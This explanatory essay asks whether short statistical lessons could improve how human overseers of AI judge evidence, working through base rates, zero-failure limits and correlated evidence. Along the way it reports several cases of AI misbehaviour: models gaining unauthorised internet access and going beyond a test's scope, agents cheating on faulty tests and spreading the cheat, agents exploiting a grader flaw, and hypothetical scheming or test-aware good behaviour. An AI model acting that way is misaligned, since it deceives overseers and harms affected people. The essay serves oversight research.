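# Can brief statistical training make human overseers of AI better at weighing evidence?

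## What AI overseers judge and what statistical training would teach them

An overseer of AI is anyone who judges how a model behaves so that a developer or regulator can train, test, approve or restrict it. Raters score or compare individual outputs, red-teamers try to make a model misbehave to find its faults, and auditors combine many results into an overall verdict. All of them work from partial evidence, either a few of the millions of answers a model will give or a set of tests that may share the same weakness. Statistics has rules for reasoning from such evidence, and psychologists have tried for decades to teach some of those rules in short lessons. Whether such lessons would make overseers better at their work is an open question, and much of the evidence on it comes from students, forecasters and analysts.

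### Three jobs

Suppose a user asks a model for a short program that removes duplicate names from a customer list. The model writes two versions, and a rater must pick the better one. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes a similar case in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, where the person judging the code may be unable to tell from reading it whether it will run. The rater then relies on clues such as a tidy layout or a confident explanation. These clues are sometimes wrong, so choosing between the versions is a matter of inference rather than taste.

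Raters also do work that looks more like detection. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items were conversations in which a model might be lying, and others were plans by an AI agent that might be unsafe. The raters were paid participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. They judged one item at a time and marked their confidence on a five-point scale.

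Red-teamers typically report an attack success rate. If 30 of 200 wordings of a forbidden request get the model to comply, the rate is 15%. Teams compare these rates to judge which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often do not support those conclusions, because many comparisons are between unlike things or rest on poor measurements. For instance, one team might count every reply that is not a refusal as a success, while another counts only replies that would help an attacker.

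An auditor's job is to combine such results into one conclusion. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses the dangers of its Claude models. The section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) uses eight numbered claims to reach an overall assessment of risk. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, audited a different section, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

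### Where the judgements go

Developers use raters' preferences to train a model to produce more of what raters prefer, so if many raters make the same mistake, training can build it into the model. Test results inform decisions about release. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards should go with it and what the next round of safety training should cover. Auditors' verdicts go into risk reports, and people outside the company depend on these reports because they cannot see most of the underlying material.

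Developers now use AI systems for much of the routine checking, but oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi and colleagues put it. They describe the human overseer as fast becoming the weak link, because each generation of models produces longer and more complicated outputs. UK AISI's researchers have built a research programme around this worry. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human oversight of AI. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context. They hold different values and dispute them. They can attend to only so much material in a given time, and they have a limited grasp of what would have happened had things been otherwise. They also often know too little about the subject to check the work.

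Statistical training is most directly relevant to biased judgement. It might also help a little with counterfactual reasoning, since weighing evidence means asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. It will not settle disputes about values or teach a rater to read code.

UK AISI's agenda gives a similar explanation for raters' errors but proposes different remedies. UK AISI lists sources of systematic error in raters' judgements, among them idiosyncratic starting assumptions, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. It looks for ways to design the rating process so that flawed judges still produce a good training signal, such as giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters' answers, letting raters talk before they decide, and supplying AI assistants. None of its eight proposals for raters involves teaching them statistics. In *Automated alignment is harder than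 you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) do mention selecting and training judges as one way to improve human judgement, but they expect such measures to fall short because human judgement is "fundamentally limited".

That is a forecast, and few people have tested it on overseers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that psychologists have documented distortions in judgement for decades but have rarely applied that work to the open-ended text that raters of AI evaluate.

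### Sampling, base rates and two kinds of correlation

Sampling means learning about a whole from a part of it. In 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network with internet access enabled. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Another 43 runs could easily have produced six such cases, or twelve. By the law of large numbers, large random samples tend to resemble their population more closely than small ones, so a few thousand runs would give a much more precise estimate of the rate.

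But they would fix it only for that set-up. The testers had disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so further runs under those conditions, however many, would not show how the model behaves with the safeguards on. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in red-teaming evidence that more data would close from gaps that it would leave open.

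A base rate is how common something is, leaving aside the evidence about a particular case. In overseers' work it can be extremely low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search the company ran after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, the written records of what its models did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew of and no others as serious.

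So a person who opened a flagged transcript at random would have had almost no chance of finding a serious incident, even though the flagged transcripts included all four. The flag was crude because it marked internet access rather than misbehaviour. But a much more accurate flag would have had the same problem. If it had wrongly marked only one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, it would still have produced some 48,000 false alarms.

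The word "correlation" covers two problems for an overseer. One is covariation, a correlation between two variables, such as a kind of prompt and a kind of bad behaviour. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. These four cases are not enough to show that telling a model "this is a simulation" goes together with break-ins. The overseer also needs to know how many runs with the same message caused no harm, and how often models broke in without having read it.

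The other problem is dependent evidence, which is evidence whose errors are correlated. Several dependent pieces support a conclusion less strongly than the same number of independent ones would. Bowkis and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the ten findings are treated as independent, scheming looks improbable. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, one error in that theory undermines them all, and the true probability of scheming is much higher. Treating dependent evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

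One claim in Anthropic's report is that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Four other claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training processes used, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but how strong depends on whether they could fail separately, which an auditor has to judge. For example, if a model had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test, that might undermine more than one of them.

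Dependence between two sources is a kind of covariation between their errors, and researchers can measure it where they know the right answers. Shi and colleagues measured it with phi, a coefficient that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. Phi was 0.60 for two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for a human panel paired with a model. Since the panel and the models were about equally accurate, a second model's agreement with the first is weaker evidence than the human panel's agreement.

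### How a training study works

Brief training means instruction that lasts from a few minutes to a few hours, such as a page of worked examples, a half-hour video or an afternoon's workshop. Cost is one reason to keep it brief. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, a half-hour lesson would cost about $7.50 per rater, or about $3,100 for all 416. A term-long statistics course isn't feasible for people who may rate for only an afternoon. Professional auditors could train for longer, and there are far fewer of them.

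To test whether a lesson works, researchers randomly assign people either to take it or to join a control group, which gets no lesson or an unrelated one. With enough people, random assignment spreads schooling, talent and motivation roughly evenly across the two groups. If the trained group then scores better by more than luck would explain, the lesson is the likely cause. Without random assignment, the same gap is hard to interpret. The panels in Shi and colleagues' study were right on 62.5% of items without AI help and on 64.5% with one form of it, but the researchers caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish what effect the help had.

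The timing of a test matters as much as who takes it. In an immediate test, the lesson is still fresh and people can guess what the experimenter wants. A delayed test, days or weeks later, measures retention, the share of the gain that remains. Transfer means using what was taught on problems or in settings that differ from those in the training. Someone who learned about small samples from examples about hospitals and then applies the idea to attack success rates has transferred it to a new subject. Using it at work, when nobody has mentioned statistics, is a further step and probably harder.

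Researchers report gains as effect sizes, usually d, which is the difference between the trained and control groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts the average trained person above about 58% of the control group, and a d of 0.5 above about 69%. Because d is a relative measure, a trained group can show a large gain and still get most of the questions wrong.

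A study of overseers also needs a set of AI outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Such sets are hard to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate collections and kept eight. Their criteria included correct labels on at least 90% of items and tasks that models had not already mastered. Textbook problems come with answers, which may be partly why so much of the research on statistical training has used them.

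### Knowing, noticing and having the numbers

A red-teamer who broke one model in 4 of 20 attempts and another in 2 of 20 might write that the first is twice as vulnerable. Knowing that small samples vary a great deal could prevent this mistake, but only if the red-teamer notices, while writing up the results, that the rule applies. Someone who reads only the published rates, 20% and 10%, would also need to know the number of attempts.

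Most tests of statistical training measure whether people know a rule, because the question usually indicates which rule applies and gives the numbers needed, as in a problem that begins "in a sample of 20". A large gain on such a problem is real, but it doesn't show what the same person would do with a pile of transcripts. Noticing that a rule applies is likely to be hardest in the auditing work that UK AISI describes, where a person watches a stream of model actions that are nearly all harmless and has to stay alert for the rare harmful one.

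Overseers only partly control whether they have the numbers they need. A lesson can teach an auditor to ask for a base rate, but someone still has to find it, and the count may be incomplete. When Anthropic first counted its incidents, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

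Access is the other obstacle. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This let auditors see more of the numbers but gave the public little more access to them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the auditors had found most informative. The auditors add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

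When pieces of evidence depend on one another, the missing number may be unknown to everyone. Bowkis and colleagues observe that two papers using the same technique are easy to spot, but that other shared flaws remain unknown, and that a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it appears independent. A trained auditor who suspects such dependence can lower the confidence of the verdict, but can only guess by how much.

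## What correct weighing requires, and what each mistake costs

Suppose an auditor has to advise a developer on whether to release a new model. The evidence consists of a monitor's flags on 100,000 transcripts from an internal trial, a clean result on 300 test transcripts, and ten favourable studies by the developer's researchers. Weighing each piece of evidence correctly takes a short calculation, and there is a tempting wrong answer in each case. The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic short, but the same problems come up in real evaluations.

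### What a flag is worth

The monitor is a program that reads transcripts and flags the ones that look like misbehaviour. Suppose it flags 90% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones, and that 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad. Before reading a flagged transcript, the auditor wants to know how likely it is to be bad.

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

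posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A flag is 18 times as probable on a bad transcript as on a good one (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds that a transcript is bad from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of about 1.8%.

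Whole numbers give the same result. Of the 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of those. The other 99,900 are good, and it flags 4,995 of them by mistake. So only 90 of the 5,085 flags are right. (Counts like these, known as natural frequencies, are also a way of teaching the rule.)

About 1.8% of the flagged transcripts are bad (90 of 5,085). An auditor who answers 90% is using the share of bad transcripts that get flagged, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. Reporting every flag as an incident would mean being wrong 4,995 times. Reading all the flagged transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take about 850 hours and find 90 real cases. But it would also be a mistake to give up on the flags after fifty false alarms in a row, because a flag still multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 18, and the flagged transcripts include 90 of the 100 bad ones.

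The odds form also shows that reducing false alarms would improve the monitor more than catching more bad transcripts. If it caught every bad transcript, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 18 to 20, and a flagged transcript would have about a 2% chance of being bad. If its false alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio would be 180 and the chance would be about 15%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes an extreme case from medicine, a blood test that screens newborns for a disorder affecting 1 in 250,000. If the test never gave a false positive, every baby who tested positive would have the disorder, but with one false positive in 13,000 healthy babies, the chance is only 4.9%. If the test also missed a tenth of the true cases, the chance would fall only slightly, to 4.5%.

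A second monitor could help a good deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If it also had the same error rates, two flags on one transcript would multiply the odds by 18 twice, giving a probability of about 24%. But two monitors built on similar models may well wrongly flag the same harmless transcripts, as Shi and colleagues' measurements of correlated errors suggest, and then the second flag would raise the probability much less.

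### What a clean run rules out

The auditor turns to the 300 test transcripts, in which the model never misbehaved. The true failure rate could still be above zero, so the auditor asks how high it could be before seeing no failures would be surprising. If the model fails with probability p each time, and the transcripts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n transcripts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

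Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no complications or had not yet had a disaster themselves. They recommended the rule for samples larger than 30.

Reading "no failures in 300" as "no failures" could be a serious mistake. Over a million conversations a day, a failure rate just under 1% means nearly 10,000 daily failures. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 300 prompts will find no failures 74% of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates that bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 independent prompts. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts.

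A clean run has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 300 is about 4.5 times as probable at the lower rate, which is useful evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is only about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. Kaur argues from this that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far. Suites of ordinary size can provide a lot of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

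The upper limit also leaves out whatever the auditor knew beforehand, so it is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. But suppose a doctor had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. The same 167 patients would then lower the doctor's 95% limit to 0.11%.

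Using the upper limit as a precaution can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in the screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If her father had used the upper limit, 3 in 13,000, as the test's false-positive rate, he would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. An estimate of 1 in 14,000, based on expert knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. Similarly, an auditor who uses a worst-case false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule makes a real flag look less serious.

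### Three hundred transcripts that count as fifty-five

So far the auditor has assumed that the 300 transcripts are independent, but the testers produced them by running 30 scenarios ten times each. A model that behaves well in the first run of a scenario will probably behave well in the other nine, so the repeats add less evidence than new scenarios would.

Survey statisticians met this problem when they interviewed several people from the same neighbourhood, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, credits the usual correction to Leslie Kish. If n observations come in groups of m, and the correlation between results within a group is r, the effective sample size is about:

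n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 300 transcripts, ten per scenario, and a correlation of 0.5 within scenarios, the divisor is 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 55. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 5.5% instead of 1%. If the correlation were zero, all 300 transcripts would count. If it were 1, each scenario would count as a single observation, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and the limit would be about 10%.

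Kaur treats this formula as only a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. With the auditor's figures, that model gives a limit of about 3.4%. The formula therefore overstates the effect of the grouping here, but the auditor who ignored the grouping would still have set the limit at less than a third of that.

By this formula, adding new scenarios improves a test more than repeating the same ones. Running the same 30 scenarios a hundred times each, for 3,000 transcripts in all, would raise the effective sample size only from 55 to 59. Adding 30 new scenarios, at ten runs each, would raise it from 55 to 110.

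Groups of this kind are common in AI testing. Miller's examples are reading tests that ask several questions about one passage and tests that ask the same question in many languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how closely results within a group agree. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this method is unreliable in small tests, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the standard correction needs about 50 groups, but the auditor has 30.

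Red-teaming can be an even more extreme case. When an expert tries a hundred prompts on a model and adjusts each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second independent trial would need a different expert, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over from the first attempt.

### Agents that copy one another

When models work in teams, the observations can become dependent because the models read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted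 cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor who watched one network would therefore have far fewer than 256 independent observations. To learn how often cheating takes hold, the auditor would need many separate networks, because each might count for little more than one observation.

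The choice of problem mattered just as much. On one programming problem, cheating reached 30% in the networks whose honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated (Vaid counts an agent once for every round it works). An auditor who had seen only the second problem and applied the rule of three to all 3,055 would have calculated an upper limit of 0.1% on the cheating rate. That limit might be fair for the second problem in that set-up, but it would have been far too low for the first.

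The 7% figure for lone agents has a different problem. The auditor could treat those agents as more or less independent because they worked separately, but they were the wrong sample for predicting what a team would do. How strongly cheating spread also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

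Something similar has happened by accident. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw spread through a shared library, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. Someone who counted those 34 passes as separate successes would have overestimated the agents' ability, because all 34 came from the same flaw in the grader.

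### Ten studies and one assumption

The auditor's last piece of evidence is the set of ten studies, each of which the model can pass or fail. A safe model passes a given study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety. The model has passed all ten. Before reading the studies, the auditor thought there was a 20% chance that the model was unsafe, which is odds of 4 to 1 that it was safe.

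If the studies are independent, the auditor can multiply their ratios. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, which raises the odds of safety to 4,096 to 1 and lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, for example that the model does not behave differently when its input looks like a test. The assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, any model passes each study with probability 0.9, safe or not. A safe model then passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.349, whether or not the assumption holds. An unsafe model can pass all ten by chance while the assumption holds (0.9 × 0.45^10, or about 0.0003) or pass them when the assumption is wrong (0.1 × 0.9^10, or about 0.0349), for a total of about 0.0352. The likelihood ratio is 0.349 divided by 0.0352, or about 9.9, so the chance that the model is unsafe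 is now about 2.5%, a hundred times the earlier figure.

That difference could reverse the decision. Suppose the developer considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Kaur sets out the standard rule, which is to release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. An estimate of 0.02% easily meets that standard, but an estimate of 2.5%, or about 1 to 40, does not.

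*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains, for very small risks, why a doubt of only 10% can undo so much evidence. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is, then the real risk is a little over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

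The auditor's case works the same way. After ten passes, the chance that the shared assumption is wrong is about 12%. If it is wrong, the studies cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, so the chance that the model is unsafe is still 20%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is almost all of the final probability that the model is unsafe.

More studies of the same kind would hardly help. Five passes give a ratio of 7.8, ten give 9.9, and further passes can never raise it above 10. But adding to the ten one study that had the same error rates and did not depend on the assumption would double the ratio to nearly 20 and halve the remaining risk. Ord and colleagues also recommend adding a second, independent argument, because it reduces the chance that both are flawed.

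In some cases extra agreement counts against the conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the example of a police line-up. Because witnesses are fallible, a biased line-up is more likely than a fair one to produce a run of identical answers. If just one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The auditor could face the same situation. Suppose a wrong assumption meant that the model would always pass every study, perhaps because it recognised each test and behaved perfectly. Then the likelihood ratio would peak at about 5.4 after five passes and fall to 4.1 after ten and 2.1 after twenty.

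### How correct studies add up to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues build a broader argument on this kind of dependence. They consider a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next model is safe, and people or other agents combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk. Some of the research may be wrong, but they make the more surprising claim that the overall estimate can be badly wrong even if every study is correct and its uncertainty is honestly reported.

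Suppose the reports on the auditor's ten studies each state a 10% chance that the study's main assumption fails. Allowing for this lowers each study's likelihood ratio from 2 to about 1.8. A careful auditor who multiplies the ten ratios gets about 395, and a 0.06% chance that the model is unsafe. Although every report was accurate and the auditor allowed for every caveat, that probability is about forty times too low, because the auditor treated one risk shared by all the studies as ten separate risks that were unlikely to occur together.

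Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to three sources. Agents that do the research may have the same weights, training data and training process, and so the same blind spots. Human reviewers share biases, so if one misses an error, the others may miss it too. And researchers in a field, human or not, tend to share assumptions, methods and concepts. They expect automation to make the problem worse, partly because copies of one model are more alike than a group of human scientists, and partly because agents would produce many more studies, with more connections between them to track. In most sciences, later results would eventually expose the mistake, but here the developer might already have released a dangerous model by then.

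Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself, but only where researchers can test their ideas and recover from being wrong. One could still object that human science has always had shared assumptions and has managed well enough. That objection is stronger for today's models, whose mistakes people can often catch, than for the much more capable models that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. Their argument also relies on reasoning and hypothetical cases, and they do not measure how strongly errors in real safety research are correlated.

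An outside review of a safety argument found a milder version of the problem. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because it failed eleven tests of situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge). Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that nine of the eleven tested essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They estimated that there were only about three distinct tests. This is a well-explained judgement, based on comparing the tests' designs rather than measuring correlations. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 2, eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 2,048, while three would multiply them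 by 8.

Dependence matters for safeguards as well as for evidence. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether several methods of making models safe fail for the same reasons, and recommends more research on methods that fail for different reasons from the leading ones. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory.

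### Mistakes that instruction could cure, and numbers that nobody has

Several of the mistakes the auditor could have made were in method. The auditor had the base rate and both error rates but might have answered 90% instead of 1.8%, or might have counted 300 transcripts instead of the 30 scenarios shown in the test plan. A short lesson could plausibly prevent such mistakes, because the right method is simple and the auditor already has the information it requires. Teaching people to notice the shared assumption is harder, because that takes knowledge of the research as well as of statistics. Experiments on correlation neglect can test whether people overlook this kind of dependence in practice and whether teaching helps.

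A trained auditor may still lack the numbers. The base rate of 1 bad transcript in 1,000 was an assumption. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a flagged transcript would have about a 15% chance of being bad, and if it were 1 in 10,000, about 0.2%. Kaur describes the rates for some of the gravest harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, as contested and largely unmeasured. To work out the likelihood ratio of a red-team result, the auditor would also need to know how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to be dangerous and against an acceptable one. Developers often build models that could be used to measure the first of these rates, but according to Kaur they almost never report the result.

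The auditor also lacks the correlation within scenarios, which measures how closely the results in a scenario resemble each other. The auditor can't estimate it from a run with no failures, because 300 identical results contain no variation. The estimate would have to come from a similar test in which the model sometimes failed, and published reports seldom provide one. Kaur examined nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the documents gave the information about dependence that a reader would need.

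The exception came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 test prompts, which puts the 95% range for the share of such prompts at roughly 0.3% to 3.1%. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and what matters to users is the share of answers that are harmful, which a reader can't calculate from the published figures. A well-trained auditor could notice the problem but would have to ask Anthropic for the missing data.

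There may be no data that show how likely a shared assumption is to be wrong. If the auditor had put that chance at 1% instead of 10%, the final risk would have been 0.3%, and at 30% it would have been 7%. Barrett and colleagues decided against giving numerical likelihood ratios for DeepMind's tests because the inputs were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was over whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead, such as "weak confirmation". The two reviewers who did this work found it valuable for making them examine the evidence from several angles, but thought its results were not directly useful.

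Past experience may not settle this either, because the dependence between studies can change. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a new model that learns to interfere with its own training. All the studies that had set this possibility aside would then fail at once, even if their errors had previously looked unrelated. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also consider relying on a few key studies, which would make the connections easier to follow but would require trusting someone to choose the studies.

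An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can still report a range for the upper limit. With 30 scenarios of ten transcripts each, the effective sample size is between 30 and 300 as long as the correlation isn't negative, so the upper limit is between about 1% and 10%. An auditor who understands this calculation can also ask for new scenarios instead of more repeats. But the same training might make auditors see hidden connections where there are none. They could then dismiss ten independent studies and hold back a safe model. A fair test of any lesson would therefore have to include some evidence that should be counted in full.

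## How people weigh evidence about AI now

The auditor's mistakes in those calculations were invented. Since 2025, several research teams have asked real people to judge AI answers and arguments that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. Some participants misjudged how strong a piece of evidence was, which is a statistical mistake. Others deferred to the model, were swayed by a well-made argument, or knew too little to check what they read. Published evaluations and audits also contain both statistical and non-statistical mistakes.

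### Judging a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned a chatbot and gave a final probability, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told them the chatbot was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

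The judges were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. According to the published figures, the model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and the judges still reached the right answer in 72 of these. However, they did not accept the model's answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

A judge's doubt can be treated like a flag from an automatic monitor. These judges doubted about 38% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, so a doubt had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The model was wrong 25% of the time, so about 40% of the doubts were justified. If the judges doubted answers at the same rates from a model that was wrong 2% of the time, only about 4% of their doubts would be justified.

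Some of the 72 successes were partly due to luck. In 20, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 came from misclicks, outside knowledge or guesses. In the remaining 40, the judges got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by asking about it in several ways.

Half the judges also read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. These judges scored 73% and the others 69%, a gap that chance could easily explain. In an unplanned comparison by Recchia and colleagues, the judges who read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

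They were also generally more cautious. Talking to the model raised their odds on its answer about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. A record of three right answers in four would justify a threefold increase for someone who starts from even odds. Yet their final probabilities had a worse Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (0.376 against 0.329). The average shift was about right, but individual judges apparently moved too far or not far enough.

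These judges had little time and only the model to consult. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the same paper, describes a test that allowed more time and online research. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kind, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. For every question they saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 (75%). Half the freelancers also got a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by always agreeing with GPT-4.

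Their research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in wrong answers rose less. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. The more likely a search is to expose a wrong answer, the more finding nothing should raise confidence. Suppose a novice's research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise confidence in an answer from 75% to about 79%. One freelancer who found nothing against a wrong answer wrote that they could have put their confidence at 100%.

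The searches were probably weak tests. Experts who reviewed the AI-written research questions for the 12 wrong answers thought that, on average, 39% of the questions would steer a novice towards the truth. Another freelancer could not understand the law in a question and chose the AI's answer because the AI was right more often than not. This was a sensible use of a base rate, but it could not show the freelancer when the AI was wrong.

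Knowing the subject may matter more than questioning the model skilfully. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions from that experiment and found that conversations ending in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns rather than 5.6. They suspect that people answered what they already knew and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions may also have taken longer to discuss. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, people will contribute less as models come to know everything those people know.

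Both newer experiments used models from 2023, judges without expert training, and questions with only two possible answers. Recchia and colleagues say the bias towards the model's answer may be weaker among experts or where answers are easier to check.

### Arguments built to persuade

Debate is one proposal for overseeing models that know more than their judges. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could undermine this method. They generated debates about four short detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side.

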